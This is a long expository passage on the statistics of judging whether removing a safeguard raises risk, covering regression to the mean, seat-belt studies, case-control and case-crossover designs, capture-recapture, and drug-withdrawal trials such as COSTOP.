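Safer places often lose their safeguards first. Suppose a city has signals at 100 quiet junctions with one crash a year each and at 100 busy ones with five each, and that removing a signal doubles a junction's crashes. The city removes the signals at the quiet junctions first. Over the next year, those junctions average two crashes each and the busy ones still average five. Anyone comparing the two groups would find 60% fewer crashes where the signals are gone, although removing them caused 100 extra crashes.

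Comparing each junction with its own past would reveal the doubling, but not what happens at the busy junctions, where the same doubling would add 500 crashes a year instead of 100. The Philadelphia signal removals have this limit. According to its entry in a public database of road-safety studies, *Crash reductions related to traffic signal removal in Philadelphia* covers the removal of "unwarranted" signals on single-lane, one-way streets and excludes major arterials. Crashes fell there, but that is weak evidence about removing a signal on a four-lane road.

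Jun and Lee's upper limit on the causal risk ratio can fail for the same reason. It assumes that the safer places did not lose the safeguard first. If companies drop human approval first for their most routine tasks, the true effect of removal may be larger than this limit.

### Dropping safeguards after a quiet spell

People also remove safeguards because nothing has gone wrong lately. This produces the opposite error, even when the safeguard does nothing at all.

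Suppose 1,000 sites each average two accidents a year, and the accidents happen independently and at random. The chance that a site has none in a given year is e⁻², or 13.5%, so about 135 sites have a clean year by luck alone. If the authority then removes a useless safeguard from only those sites, they will still average two accidents each, so their total will rise from zero to about 270 the next year even though the removal caused none of the increase.

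Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An unusually good or bad year is partly luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat itself.

Real sites differ in their true risk, so some quiet sites are lucky and others are safe. If accidents at each site occur at random around that site's own average, the number of accidents to expect next year at the sites that had none this year equals the number of sites that had exactly one. In the example, about 270 of the 1,000 sites had exactly one accident, which is the correct forecast for the sites that had none. The rule works even when the averages vary from site to site and are unknown.

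On Ontario's highways, 12,859 of 20,762 one-kilometre sections had no accidents away from junctions in one year, and 4,457 had exactly one. The rule therefore predicts 4,457 accidents the following year on the sections that had none. There were about 5,200, partly because accidents rose across the whole network.

If the province had taken a useless sign off every quiet section at the end of the first year, accidents on those sections would have gone from none to 5,200, and the removal would look disastrous. Compared with the sections that kept their signs, they would seem to have done very well, with 0.4 accidents each against 1.3. Both comparisons use correct and complete counts, but removing a useless sign has no effect, so they are wrong in opposite directions.

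### Installing safeguards after a bad spell

The more familiar version of this error concerns adding safeguards. Road authorities tend to treat the sites with the worst accident records. *Bias-by-selection* (Hauer, 1980) points out that accidents at such sites will fall on average even if the treatment has no effect, and gives a method for estimating how much of the fall comes from selection.

In the 1,000-site example, about 143 sites have four or more accidents in a year, for a total of roughly 647 accidents. If the authority installs a useless device at all of these sites, they will have about 286 accidents the next year, and the device will appear to have cut accidents by 56%. Anyone who later proposes removing it will face a study that appears to show it more than halves accidents.

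Reversed removals can mislead in a similar way. Some of the American cities whose removals failed may have put the signal back after a bad first few months. If so, crashes probably fell afterwards whether or not the signal helped, and the fall would have seemed to confirm the decision to restore it.

Road-safety researchers have known about these problems for decades. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) lists the failure to account for regression to the mean as a common pitfall. Elvik (2002) uses examples to show that a measure's estimated effect can change greatly depending on what a study controls for, and concludes that simple before-and-after studies with no controls "should never be trusted".

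The usual remedy is the *empirical Bayes* method, which the U.S. Department of Transportation describes as the current state of the practice and which the Philadelphia researchers used. It estimates what would have happened at a site without the change by combining two figures:

Expected accidents = *w* × (average for similar sites) + (1 − *w*) × (the site's own count)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when similar sites hardly differ in their true risk, because a site's own count is then mostly luck, and *w* shrinks as the site's record gets longer. In the 1,000-site example all the sites are alike, so *w* is 1. The method's estimate is therefore two accidents at each quiet site, and the useless safeguard correctly shows no effect. On the Ontario roads, the rule about sites with one accident implies a *w* of about one half for a section with a clean year.

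The method needs accident counts from sites where nothing changed, including sites with no accidents. It also can't correct for differences the researchers did not measure, such as a city choosing junctions where it already planned to lower the speed limit.

The table shows the direction of each error acting alone. When several affect the same data, the net direction is hard to guess.

| What the data leave out or ignore | How removal looks |
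| --- | --- |
| Uneventful withdrawals, when estimating the withdrawal risk | Too dangerous |
| Unreported incidents after withdrawal | Too safe |
| All uneventful cases, when withdrawals are rarer than kept safeguards | Too safe |
| All uneventful cases, when withdrawals are more common than kept safeguards | Too dangerous |
| That people removed the safeguard at low-risk places, when comparing with other places | Too safe |
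| That people removed it after a quiet spell, when comparing with the same places earlier | Too dangerous |
| That people installed it after a bad spell, when comparing with the same places earlier | Too dangerous, because the safeguard looks too effective |
| Removals that somebody reversed after incidents | Too safe |

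## Estimating a safeguard's effect from failure records with a comparison group

Researchers can still estimate a safeguard's effect from failure records if they have a comparison group. This group can come from other records in the same file, a sample of uneventful cases, or the same site at an earlier time. Road-safety researchers have looked for comparisons within the same file for decades, because the most complete American data on road deaths cover only fatal crashes.

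### Crashes in which somebody else died

The US government's Fatality Analysis Reporting System has detailed records of nearly every fatal crash in the country. Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, note that fatal crashes are only 0.5% of reported crashes, and that almost 90% of them have a single death. If a seat belt had saved that one person, the crash would not be in the file. The file therefore includes everyone who died despite wearing a belt, but only some of the people a belt saved.

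Suppose 1,000 belted drivers and 1,000 unbelted drivers each collide with another car, and all the crashes are equally violent. Belted drivers die 10% of the time and unbelted drivers 20%, so the belt halves the risk of death. The other car's driver dies 20% of the time.

| | Belted drivers who die | Unbelted drivers who die | Apparent effect of belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 50% fewer deaths |
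| Crashes with at least one death | 100 of 280 (36%) | 200 of 360 (56%) | 36% fewer deaths |
| Crashes in which the other driver died | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50% fewer deaths |

The second row shows what the file contains, which makes seat belts look less effective than they are. In the third row, Levitt and Porter correct for this by keeping only crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died, which discards about half of their data. These crashes are in the file whether or not the first driver survived, so the sample includes drivers whom belts saved and gives a better estimate.

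The distortion appears in the real file. Each person's chance of death is 54% in crashes involving two people and 27% in crashes involving five, because a crash with more people has more ways to enter the file. Among people in crashes where someone in a different vehicle died, the chance is about 7% however many people were involved.

The method needs two independence assumptions:

1. Once the researcher accounts for the severity of the crash, both drivers' belt use and their recorded characteristics, whether one driver dies is unrelated to whether the other does. This would fail if frail people tended to crash into other frail people in ways that their recorded ages don't capture.
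2. In the crashes that remain, belted and unbelted drivers with the same recorded characteristics had equally severe crashes. If belted drivers feel safe and drive faster, the method understates what belts do. If cautious people both wear belts and drive slowly, it overstates it.

Nobody can test the second assumption directly, because the file does not record how severe each crash was. Levitt and Porter try to make it more believable by adjusting for age, sex, driving record, vehicle weight, speed limit, time of day and other factors. To attribute the result to the belt, they must also assume that belt wearers are no hardier than other people in ways the file does not record.

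For people in cars in 1994–97, the correction changed the estimated reduction in deaths from belts as follows:

| Type of impact | All fatal crashes | Crashes with a death in the other vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct frontal | 33% | 50% |
| Partial frontal | 28% | 59% |
| Other | 21% | 70% |

Levitt and Porter say the correction can as much as double the measured effect, and they estimate that seat belts reduce deaths by about 60% across all vehicles. The effect in the last row more than triples, but that row includes only 869 people. Air bags were much less effective, with 16% fewer deaths in direct frontal crashes and 9% fewer overall. The published version, *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness* (2001), estimates the cost per life saved at about $30,000 for seat belts and $1.8 million for air bags.

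An estimate like this also gives the number of people saved, which can't be counted from the file. If belts prevent 60% of deaths, then for every 40 belted people who died, belts saved another 60. Levitt and Porter use this reasoning to calculate that belts saved slightly more than 15,000 people in 1997. Levitt later applied the same restriction to child restraints, as Jones and Ziebarth (2015) describe.

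Levitt and Porter's sample is unusual because it includes only crashes that killed somebody in another car. This drops every single-vehicle crash and favours heavy vehicles and head-on impacts, which are more likely to kill somebody in the other car. It could also hide a safeguard's harm in mild crashes. If an air bag kills somebody in a mild crash, the people in the other car usually survive, so the sample would contain hardly any such deaths. Meyer and Finney, in *Who Wants Airbags?*, analysed a random sample of crashes from 1997 to 2002 and found that air bags raised the risk of death, particularly at lower speeds. When they kept only the crashes with a death, air bags looked protective. This is weak evidence against air bags, because more than half of the eligible crash records were incomplete and adding further data can reverse the result.

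### Two people in the same car

An older method, *double-pair comparison*, uses only data on people who died. The file includes every road death, so the missing survivors don't matter. Leonard Evans applied the method to seat belts in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (1986) and estimated that they prevent 41% of deaths.

Kahane (2000), in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, works through the method for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. He takes cars from 1977–85 with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. In these two groups the passenger was unbelted:

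| | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver unbelted | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Driver belted | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |

The passenger deaths measure how many dangerous crashes each group of drivers had. Unbelted drivers died 0.983 times as often as the unbelted passengers beside them, and belted drivers died 0.489 times as often as theirs, so belts reduced driver deaths by 1 − 0.489/0.983, or 50%. Repeating the comparison with belted passengers also gives 50%. The reduction for both front seats together is 48%.

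This calculation assumes that a driver's belt does not change the passenger's risk, and that belted drivers would have had the same ratio of 0.983 without belts. It also requires accurate records of who wore a belt, and those records became much less accurate in the mid-1980s.

The yearly estimates of seat belts' effect centred on about 45% from 1977 to 1984, but had risen to 61% by 1986 and stayed near that level through 1999. The estimate for the same 1975–79 model cars also rose, from 48% to 63%, so the increase did not come from better belts. By August 1986, 21 states, including nine of the ten largest, had made wearing belts compulsory, which gave survivors a reason to tell the police that they had been wearing one.

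A survivor's false answer about belt use distorts even a method that counts only deaths, because it puts the car in the wrong group. Suppose neither person wore a belt, the passenger died, and the driver claims to have been belted. The passenger's death is then counted in the group with belted drivers and unbelted passengers. That group gains a passenger death but no driver death, so belts appear to protect drivers better than they do. In the 1986–99 data, the ratio for this group was 0.377, down from 0.489.

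Data from crash recorders in cars later confirmed that people had given false answers. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, studied 7,786 vehicles whose recorders had stored whether the driver's belt was buckled. In 2002, belt use in such vehicles was 94% according to police reports but 60% according to the recorders. Roadside observers that year counted 76% of drivers wearing belts.

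NHTSA scales down the later estimates by a factor that Kahane calculated from the difference between the two periods. He acknowledges that this partly assumes the earlier result is right, so he also checked it against roadside counts of belt use. The agency still uses 45% for cars and 60% for light trucks.

Levitt and Porter's data come from after the belt laws, and about nine in ten people in their restricted sample survived. Some of the difference between their 60% and the usual 45 to 50% may therefore come from false answers about belt use rather than from correcting selection bias. In their own check, an effect of 60% implies that 58% of front-seat occupants wore belts, which matches the roadside counts of the time. But the recorders later showed that belt use in crashes was typically 14 percentage points below the roadside counts, so both the implied share and the estimated effect should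 probably have been lower.

This problem doesn't arise when survivors can't misreport the characteristic that researchers are studying, such as sex. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* uses the method and finds that, in matched crashes, women between 20 and 40 are about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age.

### Frontal crashes and air bags

Researchers adapted double-pair comparison for air bags by comparing types of crash instead of people. Air bags are meant to work in frontal crashes, so researchers used deaths in other crashes as the comparison group. Earlier studies of this kind found that air bags prevent 20 to 35% of deaths in frontal crashes.

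Levitt and Porter object that this method assumes drivers with and without air bags have the same mix of crashes. Safer drivers were more likely to have air bags, and they have fewer frontal crashes because other drivers hit them more often than they hit other drivers. In two-car crashes, the ratio of frontal to other crashes was 72% lower for sober drivers than for drinking drivers.

If air bags did nothing, but drivers without them had 150 frontal deaths for every 100 other deaths and the more careful drivers with them had 100, the comparison would still suggest that air bags prevented a third of frontal deaths. When Levitt and Porter applied the older method to their own data, it gave an estimate of 42% for direct frontal crashes, compared with 16% from their own method. This criticism seems arithmetically right to me, but it does not apply to comparisons of two people in the same car,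 because they are in the same crash.

Maheshri and Winston report that the estimated effect of seat belts is 40 to 60% in such studies and in crash tests, but roughly 10% in studies that compare whole states as belt laws came in. They attribute the gap to methods that start from a crash and so miss changes in how people drive.

Part of the gap may come from different units. Maheshri and Winston support the lower figure by dividing a 2% fall in deaths by a 30% rise in belt use, which gives about 7%. But if belts prevent 45% of deaths and half of all people wear them, a 10% rise in the number of wearers cuts deaths by only about 2.9%. Their method would therefore give 29% for a belt that prevents 45% of deaths. A large difference remains even after allowing for this. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw a safeguard needs the total effect, including any change in how carefully people behave.

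### Sampling operations without incidents

*Case-control sampling* adds a sample of cases in which nothing went wrong. Researchers take the incidents, draw a sample of incident-free operations (the *controls*), and check whether the safeguard was in place in each. Suppose they find this:

| | Incidents | Sampled operations without an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard absent | 60 | 50 |
| Safeguard present | 40 | 150 |

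The odds that the safeguard was absent are 60/40 = 1.5 among the incidents and 50/150 = 0.33 among the controls. Dividing one by the other gives the *odds ratio*:

(60 / 40) ÷ (50 / 150) = 4.5

The researchers don't need to know the total number of operations, because about a quarter of the controls would lack the safeguard whether they sampled one operation in a thousand or one in a million.

When incidents are rare, the odds ratio is very close to the risk ratio, so operations without the safeguard are about 4.5 times as risky. The odds ratio overstates the risk ratio when incidents are common. If one operation in five ended in an incident, the same table would imply risks of 37.5% without the safeguard and 11.8% with it, a ratio of only 3.2.

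Getting the risks themselves takes one more number, the overall incident rate. King and Zeng give the formula. If *t* is the overall rate, *p*₁ the share of incidents without the safeguard and *p*₀ the share of controls without it, then

Risk without the safeguard = *p*₁*t* / [*p*₁*t* + *p*₀(1 − *t*)]

With an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, the calculation runs:

- Safeguard absent: (0.60 × 0.0001) / (0.60 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.9999) = 2.4 per 10,000
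- Safeguard present: (0.40 × 0.0001) / (0.40 × 0.0001 + 0.75 × 0.9999) = 0.5 per 10,000

The excess risk is about 1.9 per 10,000. The overall rate has to include unreported incidents, or both risks will come out too low. As before, the reporting rate cancels out of the odds ratio if it is the same with and without the safeguard.

With 100 incidents and 200 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.7 to 7.5. Sampling 2,000 controls would narrow the interval only to 3.0–6.8, because there would still be only 100 incidents.

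The US National Transportation Safety Board used this design in *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents* (2005), comparing 72 accidents in poor visibility with 135 flights that did not crash. According to Flying's *Weathers Risk*, the comparison flights were within 30 miles and 30 minutes of the accidents. Both groups therefore faced similar weather, so investigators could look for differences between pilots and aircraft but could not learn much about the effect of the weather itself.

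The pilots of the comparison flights all volunteered, and this reliance on volunteers is the design's main practical weakness. Suppose that in the example above, half of the operators without the safeguard refuse to take part and everybody else agrees. The controls would then include 25 operators without the safeguard and 150 with it, and the odds ratio would double to 9. False answers can instead lower the ratio. If 15 of the 60 operators who had an incident without the safeguard claim that they were using it, the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2.5.

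Some researchers take their controls from the failure records instead of recruiting them. *Use of Prescription Opioids and Initiation of Fatal 2-Vehicle Crashes* compares the driver who caused each of 18,321 fatal crashes with the other driver. This works if the drivers who didn't cause the crashes resemble drivers in general. Maheshri and Winston doubt that they do, because attentive drivers often avoid collisions that someone else starts, and so never appear in the records.

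Even perfect sampling doesn't correct for non-random withdrawal of a safeguard. *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies* (2020) states that the odds ratio has no causal interpretation if something unmeasured affects both who has the safeguard and who has an incident. It instead derives ranges for the excess risk under six patterns of cause and selection.

If the groups are comparable, incidents are rare and the safeguard never causes one, an odds ratio of 4.5 means the safeguard's absence caused 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%, of the 60 incidents without it. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* develops this kind of estimate for groups that differ in measured characteristics. The exact estimate requires the overall incident rate, which isn't needed for the approximation used when incidents are rare.

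### Comparing each site with its own past

A *case-crossover* study uses each site as its own control. For every incident, researchers check whether the safeguard was off at the time, and whether it was off at a fixed earlier time, such as the same hour a week before. Suppose 100 incidents give these answers:

| | On a week earlier | Off a week earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Off at the incident** | 24 | 50 |
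| **On at the incident** | 20 | 6 |

Only the 30 incidents in which the safeguard's state differed between the incident and a week earlier are informative. It was off only at the incident in 24 of them and off only a week earlier in 6, so the estimated risk ratio is 24/6 = 4. A careless company is careless in both weeks, so lasting differences between companies cancel out, but differences between the two weeks can still bias the estimate. If staff skip a check when they are busy, and being busy also causes mistakes, the estimate will overstate the check's effect.

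The design suits safeguards that people switch on and off, such as an approver who works only some shifts. It fails when safeguards are removed permanently. A company that removed its approval step may have had the step a week before the incident and lacked it at the time of the incident, but the reverse can't happen. The 6 in the table would therefore be zero, and removal would look infinitely dangerous even if it had no effect. A gradual trend towards removal causes a milder version of the same error. Researchers can add a comparison period after the incident, but that doesn't help if the incident made the company restore the safeguard.

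### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of unreported incidents from the overlap between two databases. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one database has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are in both. The first database therefore has 12 of the second one's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it has the same share of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

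Total incidents = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two databases contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are in neither. The reporting rate for the first database is 40%.

This assumes that being in one database makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in the other. News coverage can violate that assumption. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared incidents made headlines and were certain to enter both databases. Among the less famous incidents, the first database has 30, the second has 20, and 2 are in both. The estimate for those is 30 × 20 / 2 = 300, and the total is 310 instead of 100. Copying between databases also makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if the databases specialise in different kinds of incident, and so overlap too little, or if two reports of the same event are not recognised as such.

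In the earlier study of harm from drugs in nine hospital units, chart review found 398 events, a computer program found 275, and voluntary reports found 23. These counts add up to 79 more than the number of different events, so chart review and the computer program can have had at most 79 events in common. The estimated total is therefore at least 398 × 275 / 79, or about 1,385, and the voluntary reports would be less than 2% of that total, rather than 4% of the events found. If the computer program and chart review tended to find different kinds of harm, the estimated total is too high, and voluntary reports covered a larger share.

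Capture-recapture estimates the reporting rate but not the number of withdrawals, so it can't by itself give the withdrawal risk. Researchers can still use it to test the odds ratio's assumption that people report incidents with and without the safeguard at the same rate, by estimating the rate separately for each group.

### What an incident report would have to contain

Each method needs particular details in the incident reports, and most need something from outside the database as well.

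| Method | Needed in each report | Needed from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping incidents in which another party came to harm | Every party involved, harmed or not, whether each had the safeguard, and whose harm led to the report | Nothing, if the reports are complete |
| Double-pair comparison | The outcome and the safeguard's state for two parties in the same event | Nothing, if the reports are complete |
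| Case-control sampling | The safeguard's state, and the time, place and type of operation | The same details for a sample of uneventful operations, and the overall incident rate for absolute risks |
| Case-crossover | The safeguard's state at the incident and at fixed earlier times | Any general trend in the use of the safeguard |
| Capture-recapture | Enough detail to recognise the same incident in another database | A second database that collects reports independently |

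All of these methods except capture-recapture require knowing the safeguard's state. A report form should let people record whether the safeguard was working, had broken down, had been deliberately removed or had never existed. A study that combines the last three estimates the effect of lacking a safeguard, which may differ from the effect of removing one. If a machine logs the safeguard's state, the log is a better source than the person filling in the form, especially if that person could be penalized for the answer.

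## Withdrawal trials and what zero incidents show

Researchers can directly measure the effect of removing a safeguard if they control the removal. In a *withdrawal trial*, they start with people or sites that all have the safeguard, remove it from a random selection, follow both groups, and record which ones have an incident and which don't.

Such a trial fills all four cells of the table. The researchers know how many withdrawals there were because they made them, and they look for incidents equally hard in both groups. Because the safeguard is removed at random, the groups start with the same risk on average, even from factors that nobody measured. For example, if a council drew 50 of its 100 junctions by lot and removed their signals, the selection would not favour quiet junctions.

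### Stopping a preventive drug in Spain

Pneumocystis pneumonia is a lung infection that mostly strikes people with weak immune systems. Before preventive drugs became standard, it was the first sign of AIDS in 62% of patients. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and doctors gave a preventive drug to patients whose CD4 count fell below 200 per cubic millimetre of blood. The usual choice, an antibiotic combination called cotrimoxazole, worked very well but caused side effects in up to half of these patients. In the late 1990s, new HIV treatments brought many patients' CD4 counts back up, and doctors wanted to know whether those patients could stop taking the preventive drug.

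Lopez Bernaldo de Quiros, Miro and colleagues (2001), in *A Randomized Trial of the Discontinuation of Primary and Secondary Prophylaxis*, randomly assigned patients at 19 Spanish hospitals to stop or continue the preventive drug. All had kept a CD4 count of at least 200 for more than three months. Because patients who had already had the pneumonia were at higher risk, the trial handled them separately. The table gives follow-up in *person-years* (one person followed for one year).

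| Group | Patients | Person-years | Cases | Upper 95% limit, per 100 person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never had the pneumonia, stopped | 240 | 388 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Never had the pneumonia, continued | 234 | 371 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Had it before, stopped | 60 | 65 | 0 | 4.57 |
| Had it before, continued | 53 | 58 | 0 | 5.19 |

Nobody fell ill during follow-up. When planning the study, the researchers had assumed that at least 60% of the previously ill patients who stopped would relapse within a year, which would have been about 36 people.

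With no cases in either group, the trial can't estimate a risk ratio, but it can put an upper bound on the excess risk, because the excess can't be larger than the risk in the withdrawal group.

Doctors measured CD4 counts every three months in the patients who stopped, and restarted the drug if a patient's count fell below 200, which happened to nine of the 240. So the trial tested removal with a rule for restoring the safeguard, and provides less evidence about removal without one. Everybody also knew who was taking the drug, and two of the 240 resumed it because they were worried about the risk.

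### The rule of three

Zero cases among 60 people does not mean zero risk, but it does limit how high the risk could plausibly be. Suppose each of *n* removals independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

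When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the risk is about 1% after 300 removals without an incident. If the risk were higher, 300 removals would all pass without an incident less than 5% of the time.

The rule also works for follow-up time, with person-years in place of *n*. The previously ill patients who stopped the drug contributed 65.4 person-years, so the rule gives 3/65.4, or 4.6 per 100 person-years, against the published 4.57. For the larger group's 388 person-years, it gives 0.77, somewhat below the published 0.85. The difference is only a matter of convention. A 95% interval with 2.5% at each end uses 3.7 instead of 3, and some published tables use values in between. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula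 that lets researchers choose the confidence level, which may matter in a small early trial.

Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance is that companies should estimate the frequency from the trials in which nobody had the side effect, not from the rate of spontaneous reports. This estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 300 people took the drug in trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%, even if the side effect happens to one patient in a million.

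Later data show that the true risk can be far below its upper limit. By 2001, doctors in several European studies had 236 person-years of follow-up on patients who stopped the drug after an earlier bout of the pneumonia, also without a case. Adding these to the Spanish 65 lowers the limit from 4.6 to about 1.0 per 100 person-years. *No need for secondary Pneumocystis jirovecii pneumonia prophylaxis* (Atkinson, Miro and colleagues, 2021) reports 73 recurrences in 48,777 person-years, or 0.15 per 100, among patients off the drug with a CD4 count above 200 and the virus under control.

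At that rate, 65 person-years would produce a case only about one time in ten, so the Spanish researchers would probably have seen zero cases even though the risk was not zero. The risk turned out to be about a thirtieth of their upper limit.

### How much extra risk to allow

*Discontinuing cotrimoxazole preventive therapy in HIV-infected adults* (Anywaine, Levin and colleagues, 2018) reports on COSTOP, a Ugandan trial of the same drug that had a different result. The trial enrolled 2,180 adults who were doing well on HIV treatment and had CD4 counts of at least 250. Half kept taking cotrimoxazole and half got a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which, so doctors could not look harder for infections in the people who had stopped the drug.

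Hiding the removal with a placebo also has a drawback, because the trial then can't measure the extra care that people may take when they know a safeguard is gone. Drivers notice when a city takes down a traffic signal, so an open trial would be more relevant for signals.

No trial can prove that stopping adds no risk, because the upper limit on the increase never reaches zero. Researchers therefore decide beforehand on the largest increase they would accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*. Removal passes if the upper limit is within that margin. COSTOP's margin was 25%, so the upper limit of the *hazard ratio* (roughly the rate of first infections without the drug divided by the rate with it) had to be no more than 1.25.

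Infections that the drug can prevent occurred in 59 people on the placebo (5.4%) and 39 on the drug (3.6%). The hazard ratio was 1.57 with an upper confidence limit of 2.21, so stopping the drug failed the test.

A trial with too few incidents will fail such a test even if the safeguard is useless, so failing does not by itself show that removal does harm. Anywaine and colleagues expected about 10 infections per 100 person-years and saw about 2. With only 98 people affected, the upper limit would have been roughly 1.4 even if the two groups had done equally well, so stopping had little chance of passing. But this trial's data do also show harm, because when everyone is analysed by assigned group, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 1.03 to 2.32, entirely above 1.

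Another problem is that some people told to stop may keep taking the drug, which makes the two groups more alike and removal look safer than it is. COSTOP therefore required stopping to pass in two analyses, one of all participants and one of only those who reported taking at least 80% of their pills.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement, and the conclusion can depend on whether the margin is relative or absolute. At the infection rate the researchers expected, an increase of 25% would have meant 2.5 extra infections per 100 person-years. At the actual rate of 1.6 with the drug, it meant 0.4. The observed increase was 0.9, with an upper limit of about 1.6 by a simple calculation from the published rates. Stopping therefore failed the relative margin but would have passed an absolute one of 2.5. Weighing harm against savings requires knowing the excess risk, so an absolute margin usually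 seems better for a withdrawal, as long as the baseline risk is similar where the result will be used.

The two trials are compatible because they counted different incidents. The Spanish researchers were looking mainly for one rare type of pneumonia. Anywaine and colleagues counted every infection on a list of those that cotrimoxazole can prevent, and most were ordinary bacterial pneumonia. Malaria was also common in Uganda, and 276 people on the placebo caught it, compared with 86 on the drug. A finding that a drug is safe to stop applies only to particular harms in a particular place.

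### What a record of COSTOP's failures would have shown

Suppose somebody had built a database of infections after patients stopped cotrimoxazole, and all of COSTOP's cases had reached it. It would contain 59 people, four of whom died. The trial recorded the rest of the table as well:

| | Infection | No recorded infection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Drug stopped** | 59 | 1,032 |
| **Drug continued** | 39 | 1,050 |

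The withdrawal risk was 5.4%, the baseline risk 3.6% and the excess risk 1.8 percentage points. The groups were almost the same size, so about 39 of the 59 infections after withdrawal, or two-thirds, would have been expected even on the drug. Given the uncertainty in the hazard ratio, that share could be from 43% to 97%. Reading the 59 case files would not narrow the range, because a pneumonia that the drug would have prevented looks the same as one it would not have prevented. Two people on the drug also died of these infections.

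The database would also leave out the benefits of stopping cotrimoxazole. The drug can suppress the bone marrow, and 318 people on it had a severe blood abnormality, compared with 233 on the placebo. Deaths were almost equal, at 19 on the drug and 18 on the placebo. But 93 people on the placebo went into hospital, compared with 53 on the drug.

Anywaine and colleagues calculate that 113 people would have to take the drug for a year to prevent one of the listed infections. They conclude that continuing is worthwhile for patients at high risk of severe bacterial infections or malaria, but may not be for other patients. A reader could not have reached that conclusion from the 59 reports.

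### Who loses the safeguard

Both trials admitted only patients whose immune systems had recovered. In *Risk of pneumocystosis after early discontinuation of prophylaxis among HIV-infected patients*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the records of 660 patients at a hospital in Taiwan to see what happens when patients stop sooner. Patients who waited until their CD4 count reached 200 before stopping had 0.45 cases of Pneumocystis pneumonia per 100 person-years, compared with 2.81 among those who stopped earlier or never started. After adjusting for age, initial CD4 count and other differences, they estimated a risk ratio of 5.3, with a wide interval of 1.2 to 24.

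That average combines two very different groups. Of the 356 patients who stopped early, the 215 with no detectable virus in their blood when they stopped had one case in 323 person-years, or 0.31 per 100. The other 141 had 16 cases in 284 person-years, or 5.6 per 100. Nearly all the patients who fell ill had dropped out of care for long periods or taken their HIV drugs irregularly.

The distinction is useful because a doctor can measure the virus before deciding. It also fits the data in *Discontinuation of Pneumocystis jirovecii Pneumonia Prophylaxis*, a systematic review that reports no cases in 570 person-years among European patients who stopped prophylaxis with CD4 counts between 101 and 200 and the virus under control. The upper limit on the rate in this group is therefore about 0.5 cases per 100 person-years.

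But doctors in Taiwan chose who stopped, for unrecorded reasons, and every diagnosis in the study was presumptive. The single case among the 215 also leaves the rate uncertain, with an upper limit of 1.7 per 100.

Atkinson and colleagues' much larger European study, of patients who had already had the pneumonia, shows the same pattern:

| CD4 count | Virus in the blood | Recurrences per 100 person-years, off the drug | On the drug |
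| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 200 | Low | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 101 to 200 | Low | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Below 100 | Low | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Below 100 | High | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The differences in the first three rows could easily be chance. In the last row, being off the drug was associated with 2.3 extra recurrences per 100 person-years. Nobody chose these patients at random either, so even that figure may be wrong.

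Pooling all the patients in the study would be badly misleading. There were 284 recurrences in about 64,000 person-years off the drug (0.44 per 100) and 89 in about 10,300 person-years on it (0.86 per 100). Patients off the drug had about half the recurrence rate, mostly because they were healthier. A database of recurrences alone would make being off the drug look worse, since 76% of recurrences happened off it.

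### Repealing a motorcycle helmet law

Governments seldom repeal laws in randomly chosen states, so researchers have to rely on rates before and after a repeal. News reports often give only the counts. Missouri, for example, dropped its helmet requirement for most insured adults in 2020, and KBIA's *Repeal of universal helmet law tied to rise in motorcycle fatalities* (2024) reported that rider deaths had since increased by 47%. Without knowing whether people rode more or less after the repeal, we can't tell how much of that increase it caused.

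Florida shows how much this can matter. In July 2000 it stopped requiring helmets for riders aged 21 and over who carried $10,000 of medical insurance. Ulmer and Northrup (2005), in *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*, give enough data to measure the change in several ways:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths of riders without a helmet, 1998 to 2002 | From 15 to 198 |
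| All rider deaths, 1998–99 to 2001–02 | Up 71% |
| Deaths per registered motorcycle, same years | Up 21% |
| The same rate, relative to its 13% rise nationally | Up about 7% |

We can learn very little from the thirteenfold increase in the first row, because hardly anyone rode without a helmet before the repeal. Over the same years, deaths of riders with helmets fell from 7.6 to 3.2 per 10,000 registered motorcycles. That rate fell because fewer riders wore helmets, not because helmets had improved, and the denominator still included everyone's motorcycle.

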